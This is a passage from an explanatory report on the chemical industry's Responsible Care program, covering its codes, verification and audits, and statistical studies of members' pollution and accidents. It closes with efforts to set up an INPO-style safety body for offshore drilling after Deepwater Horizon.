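Members had to endorse the ten guiding principles and put the six codes into practice. One code covered relations with neighbors and planning for emergencies. Three dealt with running a plant: pollution, the safety of chemical processes, and employees' health and safety. The other two covered distribution and product stewardship, which means taking responsibility for a product even after selling it. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices.

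King and Lenox point out that members had to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but the codes set no required level of safety or cleanliness. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". Members were to prefer cutting waste at its source, then recycling, then treatment. But the code did not specify how much to cut, so on the wording alone, a plant that released 1,000 tons a year could comply by cutting 100 tons or one. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production process, dropping a particular solvent, or just using less paper in its offices.

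A common target would have been hard to set because members made different products in different ways. Emissions can also fall because a plant is making less. Neil Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study of the program in Australia and the United States, adds that companies often resisted publishing numerical evaluations because their lawyers feared lawsuits.

Some duties were worded so vaguely that members could almost never fail them. Under the distribution code, members had to reduce the risks of transporting chemicals by measures "appropriate to the risk level", and each company decided what was appropriate. Nash contrasts this with the code of the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members resell manufacturers' chemicals. That code required members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. An outsider can check whether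 a distributor has dropped a customer much more easily than whether a company's precautions were appropriate.

### Companies that graded themselves

In their yearly self-assessments, American members had to report continued progress, but one association publication told them to move "at the pace that's right for them". Even an honest assessment measured only whether a company had adopted the practices, not whether its plants leaked less.

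Some chemical executives admitted that self-reporting was a problem. In 1992 Robert Kennedy, chief executive of Union Carbide, the company responsible for Bhopal, conceded that its critics had a point, since companies' reports were hard to compare when they used different definitions, time periods and databases. He wanted uniform standards that outsiders could verify plant by plant, much as auditors verify a balance sheet.

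The association tightened the rules gradually. The first four rows of the table come mainly from Nash, and the last from Phillips.

| Year | Change to the US program |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Members could ask an outside team to review their management systems |
| 1996 | The board set a deadline of December 31, 1999 for adopting every practice, and let its Responsible Care committee see the names of slow members |
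| 1998 | Each member had to set at least one performance goal and report its progress publicly |
| 2000 | The board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send every member the ranking |
| 2002 | The board made third-party certification and published performance data compulsory |

Reviews were optional. A consultant assembled each review team from chemical industry managers and outsiders, including at least one person from the community. The teams interviewed panels of employees, walked around the plant and talked to neighbors and suppliers. They checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for accidents during transport, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through a review.

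After 1996, board members and staff contacted the slow companies and urged them to do more. Nash heard that some had resigned under this pressure, but the association maintained that it had not expelled anyone. It still relied on persuasion, the "velvet glove" approach.

### Two theories about a code without penalties

King and Lenox saw the program as a test of two rival theories. According to the first, embarrassment in front of peers, new norms and shared know-how are enough to change how companies behave. For example, a manager who used to stop thinking about a chemical once it left the plant might start to worry about how customers handle it.

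According to the second theory, a code without penalties suffers from adverse selection and moral hazard. King and Lenox concede that some companies that adopt a code only on paper may be naive rather than dishonest.

Both theories predict that large companies with reputations to protect will join, so membership alone cannot show which is right. If the first theory is right, members should improve faster than similar companies outside the program, even without penalties. If the second is right, companies with poor records should be especially likely to join and should then improve no faster than outsiders.

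The early program was not a very good test of the first theory, because shaming works only if somebody knows which companies are slow, and until 1996 the individual scores stayed with the consultant who added them up. The new norms had also not reached everyone. In a 1995 survey by the association, 35% of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Learning from other companies helps mainly with improvements that pay for themselves, and does little to encourage a precaution that costs a company more than it saves, like the $30 million one in the earlier example.

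Gunningham thought that an assurance problem, rather than a wish to free-ride, might be holding companies back. A company with this problem is willing to pay its share, but not if its rivals may be cheating. In the earlier example, a free-rider holds out for the $98 million it gains if only the others pay. A company with an assurance problem is content with the $80 million it gains if everyone buys the precaution, and only wants to avoid losing $18 million by buying it alone.

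The difference affects how much enforcement a program needs. Credible inspections could be enough for companies that only want assurance that others are complying, but free-riders also need a penalty. Gunningham doubted that outside checks alone would solve the problem in the chemical industry, because publishing a comparison of companies would still put only moral pressure on them. That pressure would matter least to the small companies that often had the worst records, since few people had heard of them.

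He considered INPO the striking exception among industry associations. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had studied INPO's model in some detail but taken no steps to copy it. Brian Wastle, vice president of the Canadian trade association, rejected the comparison altogether and described Responsible Care as an ethical commitment that worked through peer pressure and pride.

### Antitrust law and the lack of expulsions

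Antitrust law was one reason the association was lenient with its members, since an agreement among competitors to fine one of them or refuse to deal with it can look like a conspiracy against a rival. But King and Lenox do not claim that the law forbade expelling a member, and the association's own policy provided for expulsion.

The chemical distributors, who were subject to the same American law, did expel members. According to Nash, their association suspended several companies that missed its first self-assessment deadline in 1992, and took them back when they complied. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site audits, it expelled nine more that refused them. The association kept the companies' names secret, so expulsion did little to warn the public.

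The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Manufacturers in Responsible Care had to check how distributors handled their chemicals, and their contracts let them audit distributors freely, so a distributor with many suppliers faced many different audits. The distributors wanted to replace these with one common audit, which had to be strict enough to satisfy the manufacturers. A manufacturer that left its own association risked much less, because it could still benefit from the association's lobbying.

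Large manufacturers could also put pressure on small companies directly. Dow audited new customers before agreeing to supply them with hazardous materials and was prepared to drop those that did not improve. Gunningham thought this was the most promising way to reach small companies that had never joined the program. But a manufacturer may hesitate to drop a cheap supplier if competitors will keep buying from that supplier, and small companies cannot put similar pressure on a company like Dow.

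There is also a respectable argument against expulsion. Moffet and colleagues point out that an expelled company still affects the industry's reputation, even though the association can no longer influence the company. However, if members know that the association will never expel anyone, an expulsion policy cannot deter them. The distributors' experience suggests that an association can sometimes bring companies back into line with a temporary penalty.

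### Outside verifiers in Canada

Canada's chemical producers, who invented Responsible Care, relied on peer pressure too, but they made outside checks compulsory earlier. In 1984 their association began requiring members to commit to its principles. Some members had been reluctant to sign, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would use the principles as the standard of care after an accident. The association twice asked the Competition Bureau, which administers Canada's antitrust law, for its opinion of the program, and both opinions were favorable.

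A new Canadian member had three years to adopt 152 requirements. In 1994 the association reported that companies with at least three years of membership had adopted about 98% of them, but this figure came from the companies themselves. That year it introduced compulsory verification by a team of industry experts, a member of its national advisory panel and someone from the community around the plant. The panel, made up of outside experts and environmental and labor advocates, had recommended outside checks.

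According to Gunningham, the teams in the trials began by asking the chief executive how he knew that his company was complying. They then went down through the company looking for the managers, internal audits and follow-up he had described. A chief executive who relies on assurances from his staff will have trouble answering the question, so it tests his knowledge as well as his intentions. The full verification also included interviews with suppliers, customers and residents. The association later made companies repeat it every three years.

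In *CIAC congratulates the following member companies for successfully completing their Responsible Care®* (2017), the Canadian association, by then renamed the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada, explains that it put the reports on its website so that employees, neighbors and government agencies could follow a company's progress. Companies in the American voluntary reviews of the 1990s could keep their reports private.

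Peer pressure was also more organized in Canada. Chief executives met every quarter in six regional groups to compare their progress. Wastle said having to admit failure in front of the others was so unpleasant that only one member had ever withdrawn without meeting the minimum standards. He later said the association had asked one company to leave because it was not doing the required work with the public.

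Moffet and colleagues found some of the Canadian verification criteria vague, and the teams were not licensed auditors like those who check a company's accounts. Like the American reviewers, they looked mainly at management systems and did not measure performance. A resident on the team may notice that a company has ignored complaints about a smell, but probably cannot judge whether a pressure valve is the right size. The industry experts can judge the valve, but their industry benefits from a good report.

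### Compulsory certification in the United States

By 2002 the American association, by then called the ACC, had several reasons to change the program. According to Phillips, performance had leveled off in some areas, outsiders gave the program little credit, and regulation had caught up with it. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required, but by 2002 only 25% did. She does not explain how the association calculated these shares. If they are roughly right, a company that only obeyed the law in 2002 would have met about three-quarters of the program's requirements.

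Customers also wanted outside checks. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. ACC tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford doubted its verification process and wanted an independent audit.

Members argued intensely about the proposal. Some feared that audits would turn an ethical program into paperwork, and others doubted that management systems improved performance. The industry was in a downturn, and no company wanted another audit. The majority still accepted certification. In a trade magazine column, *Caring about responsible care*, Basta (2004) expected the new system to take effect at the start of 2005.

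Members could choose between two certificates. One covered the Responsible Care Management System, the association's own standard for health, safety, security and the environment. The other, RC14001, added 27 requirements to ISO 14001, so a company could satisfy both the association and customers like Ford with a single audit. Auditors visited a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Phillips reported in 2006 that they had certified more than 50 headquarters and an estimated 100 plants.

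Certification ended the early program's practice of accepting a company's own word that it complied. But the auditors check whether a company has a working system for setting goals, training staff and correcting faults, and a company can have such a system and still set modest goals. ACC also adopted a rule that it would publish each member's performance data. This partly made up for the problem by letting outsiders compare results, though how well that works depends on how accurately companies report.

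ACC's membership also shrank, from 191 companies in 2000 to a little over 120 when Phillips wrote. Certification may have driven some companies out, but mergers and the downturn could also explain the fall. ACC does not seem to have expelled any company for breaking the code since then, although a company under pressure can leave quietly. According to SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*, 21 state legislators from ten states later asked ACC to expel three makers of flame retardants, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, for unethical behavior. Politicians had evidently noticed the expulsion rule, but it was hard to use because the three companies were the main producers of one type of flame retardant and ACC represented their interests.

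The American Chemistry Council now lists five obligations for members. The chief executive must sign the guiding principles, and the company must report its performance, obtain certification, undergo a third-party audit and implement three codes, which cover product safety, process safety and security. Companies must renew the certificate every three years, according to *Chemical Responsible Care*, a guide by the certification firm BSI. The council was still publishing members' safety data in July 2026.

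The auditors are independent of the companies they visit, but the trade association, ACC, writes the standard they apply. ANAB, an American accreditation body, approves firms to audit against that standard under an agreement with ACC, according to ANAB's *RCMS® Approval Program and Audit Service Providers*.

Canada is now giving up its separate system. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada first accepted the American certificates as an option in 2017. In February 2026 it announced, in *Canada and U.S. Chemistry Leaders Strengthen Responsible Care® through MOU*, that they would become the only option for its members. The two associations expect fewer duplicate audits and clearer rules for companies that operate in both countries.

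The associations did not say in their announcement whether community members would keep their places on Canadian teams. As recently as 2025, the team that verified CCC Sulphur Products met the company's local advisory panel and commented on how well its members knew the community's history, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Verification Report for CCC Sulphur Products* (2025). The association was still posting Canadian audit reports on its website in August 2026, so the public could still read the findings. But if professional auditors replace the mixed teams entirely, residents will no longer help decide which questions to ask.

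### Gunningham's proposal to share enforcement

Gunningham argued in 1994 that better audits would not be enough, and that a trade association should not enforce the code alone because its members pay it to fight regulation. In Australia, officials and community groups blamed the chemical association for delaying, by more than four years, rules that would have given workers information about hazardous substances. The same association was asking companies to honor a community's right to know about chemical hazards. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency complained in 1993 that the American association sent similarly mixed messages.

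He proposed that industry, government and outside parties share the work. The government would set minimum results for every chemical company, whether or not it belonged to the program. The codes would become practical guidance, and a company could use another method if it could prove, when challenged, that the method was as good. Officials would stop inspecting members regularly and instead review members' own monitoring and outside auditors' reports, listen to public complaints, and step in when self-regulation failed.

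This would free government inspectors to concentrate on companies that had refused to join, which were often the worst polluters. It would also remove the advantage of staying out, since outsiders would have to meet standards at least as strict as the members', a requirement no trade association could impose by itself.

The weak point is the promise to stop regular government inspections of members. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member of the Canadian association, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws. The association treated violations as a warning sign and did not automatically withdraw a company's certification. Its defenders replied that members were more willing than other companies to fix violations without being prosecuted. That may be true of most members, but the second theory predicts that some companies join to hide. Ending regular inspections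 of members would give those companies another reason to join, so regulators would need to keep making some unannounced visits to members' plants.

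## Whether the program's members polluted less and had fewer accidents

Most chemical companies did not join Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for INPO. Members cut their toxic releases no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. In one comparison, members had fewer serious accidents, although the largest estimates of the difference are hard to believe. Almost all of this evidence comes from before outside audits became compulsory.

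### How King and Lenox measured pollution

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which collects the reports in the Toxic Release Inventory. The rule applies to plants that have at least ten full-time employees and either make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year or use more than 10,000 pounds. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

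King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity because some chemicals can do far more harm per pound than others. They took the weights from the rules on accidental spills, which require a company to act on a spill of one pound of arsenic but set the threshold for isopropyl alcohol at 5,000 pounds. They divided the pounds released of each chemical by its threshold and added up the results for 246 chemicals, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. Their findings did not change when they tried a different toxicity scale.

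Large plants release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally release, and subtracted that from what it did release:

RE = E − E*

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

E is the plant's weighted releases in a year, E* is the expected amount, and s is the plant's size in employees. King and Lenox estimate α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each sector in each year, and the squared term allows releases to rise faster or more slowly than size. The difference, RE, is the plant's relative emissions. They standardize it so that zero is normal for the plant's size and sector, and a positive score means the plant released more than expected. A company's score is the average for its plants, weighted by plant size.

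In an invented example, a plant releases 60 units when the expected figure for a plant like it is 40. If actual releases in the sector typically differ from the expected figure by 20 units, the plant's score is 1. The next year the plant cuts its releases to 50, but the expected figure falls to 28, so the difference is 22 units and the score is 1.1. The plant has cut its pollution by a sixth, but its score is worse because similar plants cut theirs by more. So King and Lenox's finding that members improved more slowly does not mean that members' pollution rose.

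### Which companies were members

In 1990, members were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other chemical companies. (King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students which companies or brands they recognized.) Members also tended to work in dirtier sectors, and they released more than expected for their size and sector. The correlation between membership and releasing more than expected was statistically clear but weak, at 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Membership's correlation was 0.27 with working in a dirty sector and 0.30 with size.

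Adverse selection would produce this result, but most of these companies had not chosen the program. The trade association imposed the code on its existing members. In the data for 1988 to 2001 that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compiled for *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 89% of the observations of members' plants involve owners that had been in the association in both 1988 and 1989. These owners joined before the code existed, so it cannot have attracted them.

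The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of whether the program attracted heavy polluters. They also had higher relative emissions than the companies that stayed out, though the link was weaker than for the 1990 members. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join or that clean ones left to protect their reputations. The program therefore had a disproportionate number of poor performers, but they came mostly from its original membership.

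*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) draws on this work and on a study Lenox wrote with Nash. Lenox writes that the companies that benefited from Responsible Care without joining were mostly small or made few chemicals, and that dirtier companies in dirtier sectors were more likely to join and do little.

A company's customers can also influence whether it joins. About a third of the members of the textile manufacturers' association adopted its optional environmental code. According to Nash, those members tended to supply clothing companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. These suppliers had a business reason to look responsible, whether or not they polluted less.

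### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox then measured how much each company's relative emissions improved from year to year after 1990, allowing for differences in size, sector, fame and starting level. The table gives the difference between members and non-members, and a negative number means members improved more slowly.

| Comparison | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
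|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, main model | −0.045 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Companies, fixed effects | −0.070 | 0.040 | No |
| Plants, main model | −0.021 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Plants, fixed effects | −0.009 | 0.021 | No |

The main models compare members with non-members. If members differ in some way that the data do not capture, such as having older equipment, the estimated effect of the program may include the effect of that difference. A fixed-effects model removes lasting differences by comparing each company with itself over time, but it can estimate the program's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period.

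The estimates in the two fixed-effects rows lost significance for different reasons. For companies, the estimated shortfall grew, but the standard error nearly tripled, so the estimate was too imprecise to confirm a shortfall. For plants, the shortfall itself fell by more than half. King and Lenox described their evidence that members improved more slowly as weak. They were more confident that the program had not made members improve faster, since all four estimates were negative.

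Other accounts of the study leave out some of this caution. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), in the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, described members' improvement as significantly slower. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite the study as evidence that voluntary programs can be counterproductive.

In another test, King and Lenox included the years before the program and measured the percentage change in each company's or plant's own releases. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Members' rate rose by only 1 to 11 points, and by less than non-members' in every model. This difference stayed significant with fixed effects, so it is stronger evidence against the program than the results in the table. The test's weakness is that it covers only three years before the program.

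The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led non-members to improve more than members, perhaps by drawing the attention of activists and neighbors to the companies outside it. If so, the program benefited the public even though comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure. But the government was also tightening its rules in those years, and the study cannot separate the program's effect from the effect of those rules.

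The measurements have other weaknesses. The inventory does not record how much a plant produces, so King and Lenox used the number of employees instead, and estimated that number for most years. A member with efficient production lines would have few workers for its output and so look dirty for its size. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than others. If either problem made members look worse than they were in 1990, they may have progressed more slowly partly because they had less pollution left to cut.

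### A second study of members' pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the earlier study could not settle the question because its fixed-effects results depended on a few plants whose membership changed and its estimates of plant size relied on bad data. Each plant reports the ratio of this year's production to last year's. A plant whose output fell by 20% should report 0.8, but they found that such a plant might report 8 or 80.

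The study used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that makes a company more likely to join but does not itself affect the pollution being measured. The study's example is Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the program's pollution code costs Dow less to follow, and Dow is more likely to be a member. The same pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. So if the Louisiana plant pollutes less when pressure in New Jersey leads Dow to join, the program probably caused the reduction.

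The working paper covers 18,850 yearly observations of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted much more per employee, even after allowing for size and sector. With the instruments, the difference fell to about 5% and was not statistically significant, with a likely range from 2% less pollution to 12% more. In models that let the effect differ between periods, members' plants polluted 7% to 9% more than comparable plants.

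The study the two economists published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, and its estimate was larger. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled almost four years of that decline.

The published version is probably the better guide, but the change from about 5% to 15.9% shows how much the size of the effect depends on the sample and the method. One instrument, which used a company's membership in the association before 1989 to predict whether it was later in Responsible Care, is also open to doubt. Companies that had belonged for years may have differed from newcomers in ways that affected their pollution, such as having older plants. The finding that the program did not reduce pollution is much more certain than any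 estimate of how much it increased pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for plants that the program had helped, and found a clear reduction in pollution at only about 1% of members' plants. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better than the others, and the increases occurred mainly at cleaner ones. That pattern suggests moral hazard, since a plant with a good record has room to let it slip. But dirty plants have the most to learn from other companies, which could also explain the pattern.

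### Fewer serious accidents, perhaps

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar data to study safety at 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. Employers must report these accidents to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

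The data include only 304 accidents in nearly 24,000 yearly observations of plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the same work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had higher accident rates before any adjustment. But members' plants were also larger, with an average of 264 employees compared with 102 elsewhere, and a plant with more workers has more people who can get hurt. Once the economists adjust for such differences, members have the lower accident rate.

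| Method | Accidents at members' plants, per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison with non-members | 0.47 more |
| Comparison with similar plants (matching) | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrumental variables | 2.99 fewer |

The matched analysis compares each member's plant with non-members' plants that, judging by the data, were about as likely to belong to the program. If members' plants would otherwise have had about 2.25 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 0.66 is a fall of nearly 30%. Matching can miss differences that aren't in the data, such as how good a plant's managers are.

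The instrument in the third row is the share of a company's toxic releases that the Clean Air Act classes as hazardous air pollutants. The law required companies with a high share to install new controls, so the program's pollution code added little to their costs and they were more likely to join. The economists argue that the controls had no direct effect on accidents. Burning off or absorbing a gas before it leaves a chimney is different work from fitting machine guards or watching the pressure in a tank. But companies with a high share of these pollutants may handle different chemicals, some of which may burn or explode more easily. The study adjusts for each plant's sector and pollution, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

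By this method, the program cut accidents by 69.3%, but that figure is probably much too high. It implies that without the program, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The economists also made a separate estimate for 212 of the 304 accidents, those that involved process safety or a breach of rules related to the program's codes. They estimated that the program prevented 5.75 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, which is more than the estimated fall in accidents of every kind. Both estimates can be right only if the program caused many other accidents, which is implausible. More likely, there were too few accidents for the model to measure the size of the effect.

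The main results were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. But both methods that correct for differences between plants gave results in the program's favor, and one of them, the matched comparison, does not depend on the instrumental variable. A modest reduction in serious accidents is plausible.

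Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate savings of at least $180 million a year. That minimum is based on about seven avoided accidents at 1,037 plants, at $26 million each in property damage. The $26 million figure comes from studies of accidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. It seems high for an average accident in this data, because an accident can hospitalize three workers without destroying much equipment.

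### Why accidents and pollution could differ

An accident costs the company that has it a great deal of money. In the earlier example, a precaution that costs $30 million saves the company $12 million. Suppose another precaution also saves it $12 million but costs only $5 million. A company that doesn't take this precaution loses its own money, so it isn't free-riding. Its managers may not have noticed that the precaution would save more than it costs.

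A program without penalties can correct that kind of mistake. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran call Responsible Care an "attention correction device" because its self-assessments and peer pressure made chief executives think about safety. Once senior managers care about safety, workers have their own reason to cooperate, since they are the ones who get hurt. Better safety practices can also lower a company's insurance and liability costs.

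Pollution is different because most of the harm falls on other people. The law did not limit several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company could often release them without paying anything. Cutting releases usually meant buying equipment or redesigning a process, which demands far more of a company than a chief executive's attention does. The two studies therefore found roughly what the free-rider argument predicts, which is that companies improve somewhat, but only where they gain from it.

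Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that because the program began in response to Bhopal, managers may have put its code on process safety ahead of the one on pollution.

Differences in the data could explain some of the contrast instead. Companies report their own releases and often have to estimate them. If joining the program made a company measure its releases more thoroughly, its reported pollution could rise while its real pollution fell. An accident that kills someone is much harder to miss or hide. King and Lenox's fixed-effects models can correct for a company that always overstates its releases, but not for one that starts counting better after it joins.

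The two results also come from different instruments, which may explain part of the gap between them. None of these figures show whether the program made very large releases, like the one at Bhopal, less likely. Such releases are the main danger to people who live near a plant, but a sample of 304 accidents contains too few of them to measure an effect.

### The industry's case

The chemical industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half, and members' plants made especially large cuts. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% at other plants. Over ten years, that is a fall of more than 70% at members' plants and less than 25% at the others.

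These averages and the finding that members did no better can both be true. Pollution varies enormously from plant to plant, so a few very dirty plants largely determine the average. The statistical models use percentage changes and give each plant about the same weight. If members made deep cuts at a few of their worst plants and did little at the rest, their average would fall quickly even though the typical member's plant did no better than others. Members also started out polluting much more, so they had more to cut.

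The average is arguably the better measure, since neighbors' exposure depends on the total amount of a chemical released, not on the average percentage change. But it does not show that Responsible Care caused the cuts, because the Clean Air Act was forcing large emitters, many of them members, to install new controls in the same decade.

Also, only one of the program's six codes dealt with pollution. Nash describes interviews that researchers held in 1995 at 16 medium-sized members. Some had only written down what they already did, or used the program to advertise it. Others had involved their designers and marketing staff, and a few called the program a "whole new way of thinking". All 16 now checked the safety practices of the companies that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. Most also had more employees working on relations with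 neighbors. These changes would hardly show up in the Toxic Release Inventory, but they are also little evidence of whether the members' own plants were cleaner.

The association also argued that companies could cut pollution more cheaply through self-regulation than under new government rules. But according to King and Lenox, by 1998 some industry leaders were publicly admitting that the program's performance had been disappointing and that gentle pressure might not be enough.

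### Outside audits and accidents

Compulsory outside certification began in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010. It compares the change in accidents at members' plants after certification with the change at other plants over the same years. The estimated effect of certification on accidents was not statistically significant.

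This may mean that the audits had no effect, or that the study could not detect one. If accidents were about as rare as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, the 10,315 yearly observations would include only about 130 accidents. With so few, the study could easily miss a moderate improvement.

The result is still a reason not to expect much from audits alone. By the late 1990s, most members had probably built the management systems that the certification auditors looked for. If the earlier program had already corrected the obvious mistakes that were cheap to fix, the auditors would have had fewer to find.

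### Whether penalties would have helped

King and Lenox concluded that the program had suffered from opportunism because it had no explicit penalties. Their results are consistent with that explanation but do not test it, because every member faced the same rules and they could not compare companies that risked a penalty with companies that did not.

Another explanation, that the program's pollution code did not say how much to cut, fits the results about as well. Members afraid of expulsion could still have complied by making very small reductions. To get lower pollution, the association would probably have needed a numerical target as well as a penalty.

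King and Lenox found support for their view in INPO, which the NRC backed. They acknowledge that the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, and either difference could explain a better record.

They suggest that the penalties should come from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press. Outsiders could look up members' toxic releases throughout the 1990s because the government published them. But King and Lenox needed several databases and a good deal of statistics to work out which plants were dirty for their size and sector. Few neighbors or investors could have done that, so publishing the raw numbers exposed laggards less than one might expect.

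If the program did reduce accidents, peer pressure without penalties worked for precautions that saved companies money, so the case for penalties is strongest where the benefit goes to other people, as with cutting pollution. Even their shared reputation did not give companies enough reason to pollute less. The share-price losses that Barnett and King measured shrank anyway, so members got much of the protection they wanted without becoming cleaner than their rivals.

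Nash proposed a more direct test in 2002. The chemical distributors' association had expelled companies that refused outside checks, and she wanted researchers to compare distributors that handled the manufacturers' products with distributors that did not. If the first group operated more safely, that would support the argument for enforcement, though it would not separate the effect of the threat of expulsion from the effect of the threat of losing a supplier. Because the association refused to name the companies it expelled, it would be harder to find out whether they were the dangerous ones.

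## Attempts to extend the nuclear model to offshore drilling and new reactor companies

In 2010 a presidential commission began looking at whether oil companies should set up their own version of INPO. By 2026 INPO was trying to recruit reactor companies that had never run a plant. In both cases many companies stayed out, and their reasons help explain why the utilities had all joined.

### What the Deepwater Horizon commission recommended

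On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 men on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Barack Obama appointed a commission to recommend changes. By August its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, was talking about an oil industry body modeled on INPO, alongside strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. Nuclear executives liked the idea. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

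In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its report, the commission argued that oil companies had much the same reason as the utilities to police one another. After the blowout, insurance premiums reportedly rose by up to 50% for deepwater rigs and up to 25% in shallow water, so companies that had nothing to do with the accident paid for part of it. The industry could easily afford an inspection body. The government also had strong leverage, because it could make joining a safety institute a condition of the federal leases that companies need to drill offshore.

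The commission also saw obstacles. The utilities ran a small number of known reactor designs at 66 fixed sites, whereas drilling rigs move around and oil companies compete partly on technology. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that inspections might reveal information that companies wanted to keep from rivals. An oil company would also be much more nervous than a utility about letting a competitor's engineers inspect its work.

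Contractors were another difficulty, because oil companies don't drill wells alone. Transocean operated the Deepwater Horizon and employed nine of the men who died. Halliburton supplied the well's cement, which had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks before the blowout, 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. An institute that inspected only oil companies could easily have missed both problems.

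Another problem was that the industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), both lobbied for the industry and wrote many of its safety standards. The Interior Department adopted many of these standards as federal rules. One industry representative told the commission that API's proposed standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. Such standards give laggards little reason to improve. API had also spent years opposing a federal rule that would have required every company to adopt a safety management system.

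The commission therefore wanted a safety institute separate from API. The institute's own staff and engineers on loan from the industry would audit companies, starting with the riskiest wells because there were too many to inspect at once. Companies might have to show their scores to their directors and insurers. Commission staff also wanted the institute to be able to reward and penalize companies, according to Insurance Journal (2010).

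API disagreed, saying that a single accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry and that it was already developing a safety program for deepwater drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

The commission wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC to close Peach Bottom, which gives INPO more credit than the record supports. Anyone who relied on this account could overestimate what an industry body can do by itself. But the commission also insisted that self-policing could only supplement government oversight. As a warning, it described a voluntary program, started by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the program four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

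### The Center for Offshore Safety

API and other industry groups responded by setting up the Center for Offshore Safety, although the commission had wanted to keep API, a lobbying organization, out of the industry's safety body. API still offers the Center's audit guidance and annual reports on its website, at *The Center for Offshore Safety*.

Much of the Center's influence comes from a federal rule. After the blowout, the Interior Department made safety management systems compulsory, and an outside firm must now audit each operator's system. Operators send the audits to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the current federal regulator. BSEE approved the Center as the first body to accredit the auditing firms, and it was the only one at the time, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*. So even companies that have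 never joined the Center need an auditor that meets its requirements. Gunningham had wanted the government to set similar minimum duties for outsiders in the chemical industry.

But the Center leaves auditing to firms it accredits. Like the certification auditors under Responsible Care, these firms mainly check whether a company has a working management system, a much narrower review than an INPO evaluation. By 2022 the Center had accredited five auditing firms, and dozens of its members held certificates (World Oil, 2022).

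In 2016 a committee of the National Academies called for an independent safety organization with no advocacy role. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016), the committee suggested making the Center independent and said that every company working offshore could be required to join. It counted about 75 well operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 service and supply companies in the Gulf. It also thought the industry would probably resist demands from a regulator.

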